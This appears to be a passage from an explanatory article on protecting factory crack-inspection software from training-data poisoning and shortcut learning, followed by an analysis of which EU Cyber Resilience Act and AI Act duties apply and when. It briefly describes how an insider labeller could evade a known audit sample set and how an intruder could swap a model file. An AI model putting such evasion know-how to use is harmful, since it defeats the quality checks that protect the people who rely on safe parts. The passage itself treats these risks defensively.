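Plants often paint defective samples red so that nobody ships them, but a model may then reject a casting because of the paint rather than the crack. The paint should be on a side that the camera doesn't see. Photographs of these samples must stay out of the training set, because the network could memorise them. A labeller who knows which castings are in the sample set could label similar cracks correctly and mislabel the rest, so the factory should regularly expand the set with defective castings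 found by re-inspection.

### Official guidance and EU law

The 2025 guidance creates no legal duties. Two European Union laws could apply to inspection software, but as of December 2026 only one relevant duty has taken effect.

| Rule | Date of application | Does it cover the castings program? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Probably, if a company sells it in the EU |
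| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 | Probably, for new or substantially modified products |
| AI Act, Article 15, for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | No, because the list doesn't include inspecting parts |
| AI Act, Article 15, for regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Probably not |

The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against poisoning of training data and manipulation of pretrained components. Systems that keep learning must also limit the risk that their own biased outputs distort later results.

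 The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to the dates in the table, because the technical standards were late.

Most inspection software will probably never have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 regulation adds that AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. This exclusion does not cover systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which could include a system that checks brake parts for cracks.

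However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the regulated product. The castings program stays in the factory when the car leaves, so it does not seem to fit this description. A camera built into a lift to look for worn cables would be part of the lift and could therefore qualify. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, so this reading could change. For AI in machinery, the 2026 regulation moves the requirements into the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must amend by August 2028.

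The Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering hardware and software on the EU market that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes Commission guidance that this can include standalone computer software. A commercial inspection program that receives images from a camera is therefore probably covered, even if it never connects to the cloud. A program that a factory writes only for itself probably isn't, because the factory doesn't put it on the market.

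The software's manufacturer is responsible for reporting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page states that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that this also applies to older products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

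It is less clear whether a manufacturer would have to report a poisoned model. If an intruder used a flaw in the program to replace the model file, that flaw would be an exploited vulnerability. But if a factory's own labeller marked cracked castings as good, the program would have worked as designed, and its manufacturer would probably have nothing to report.
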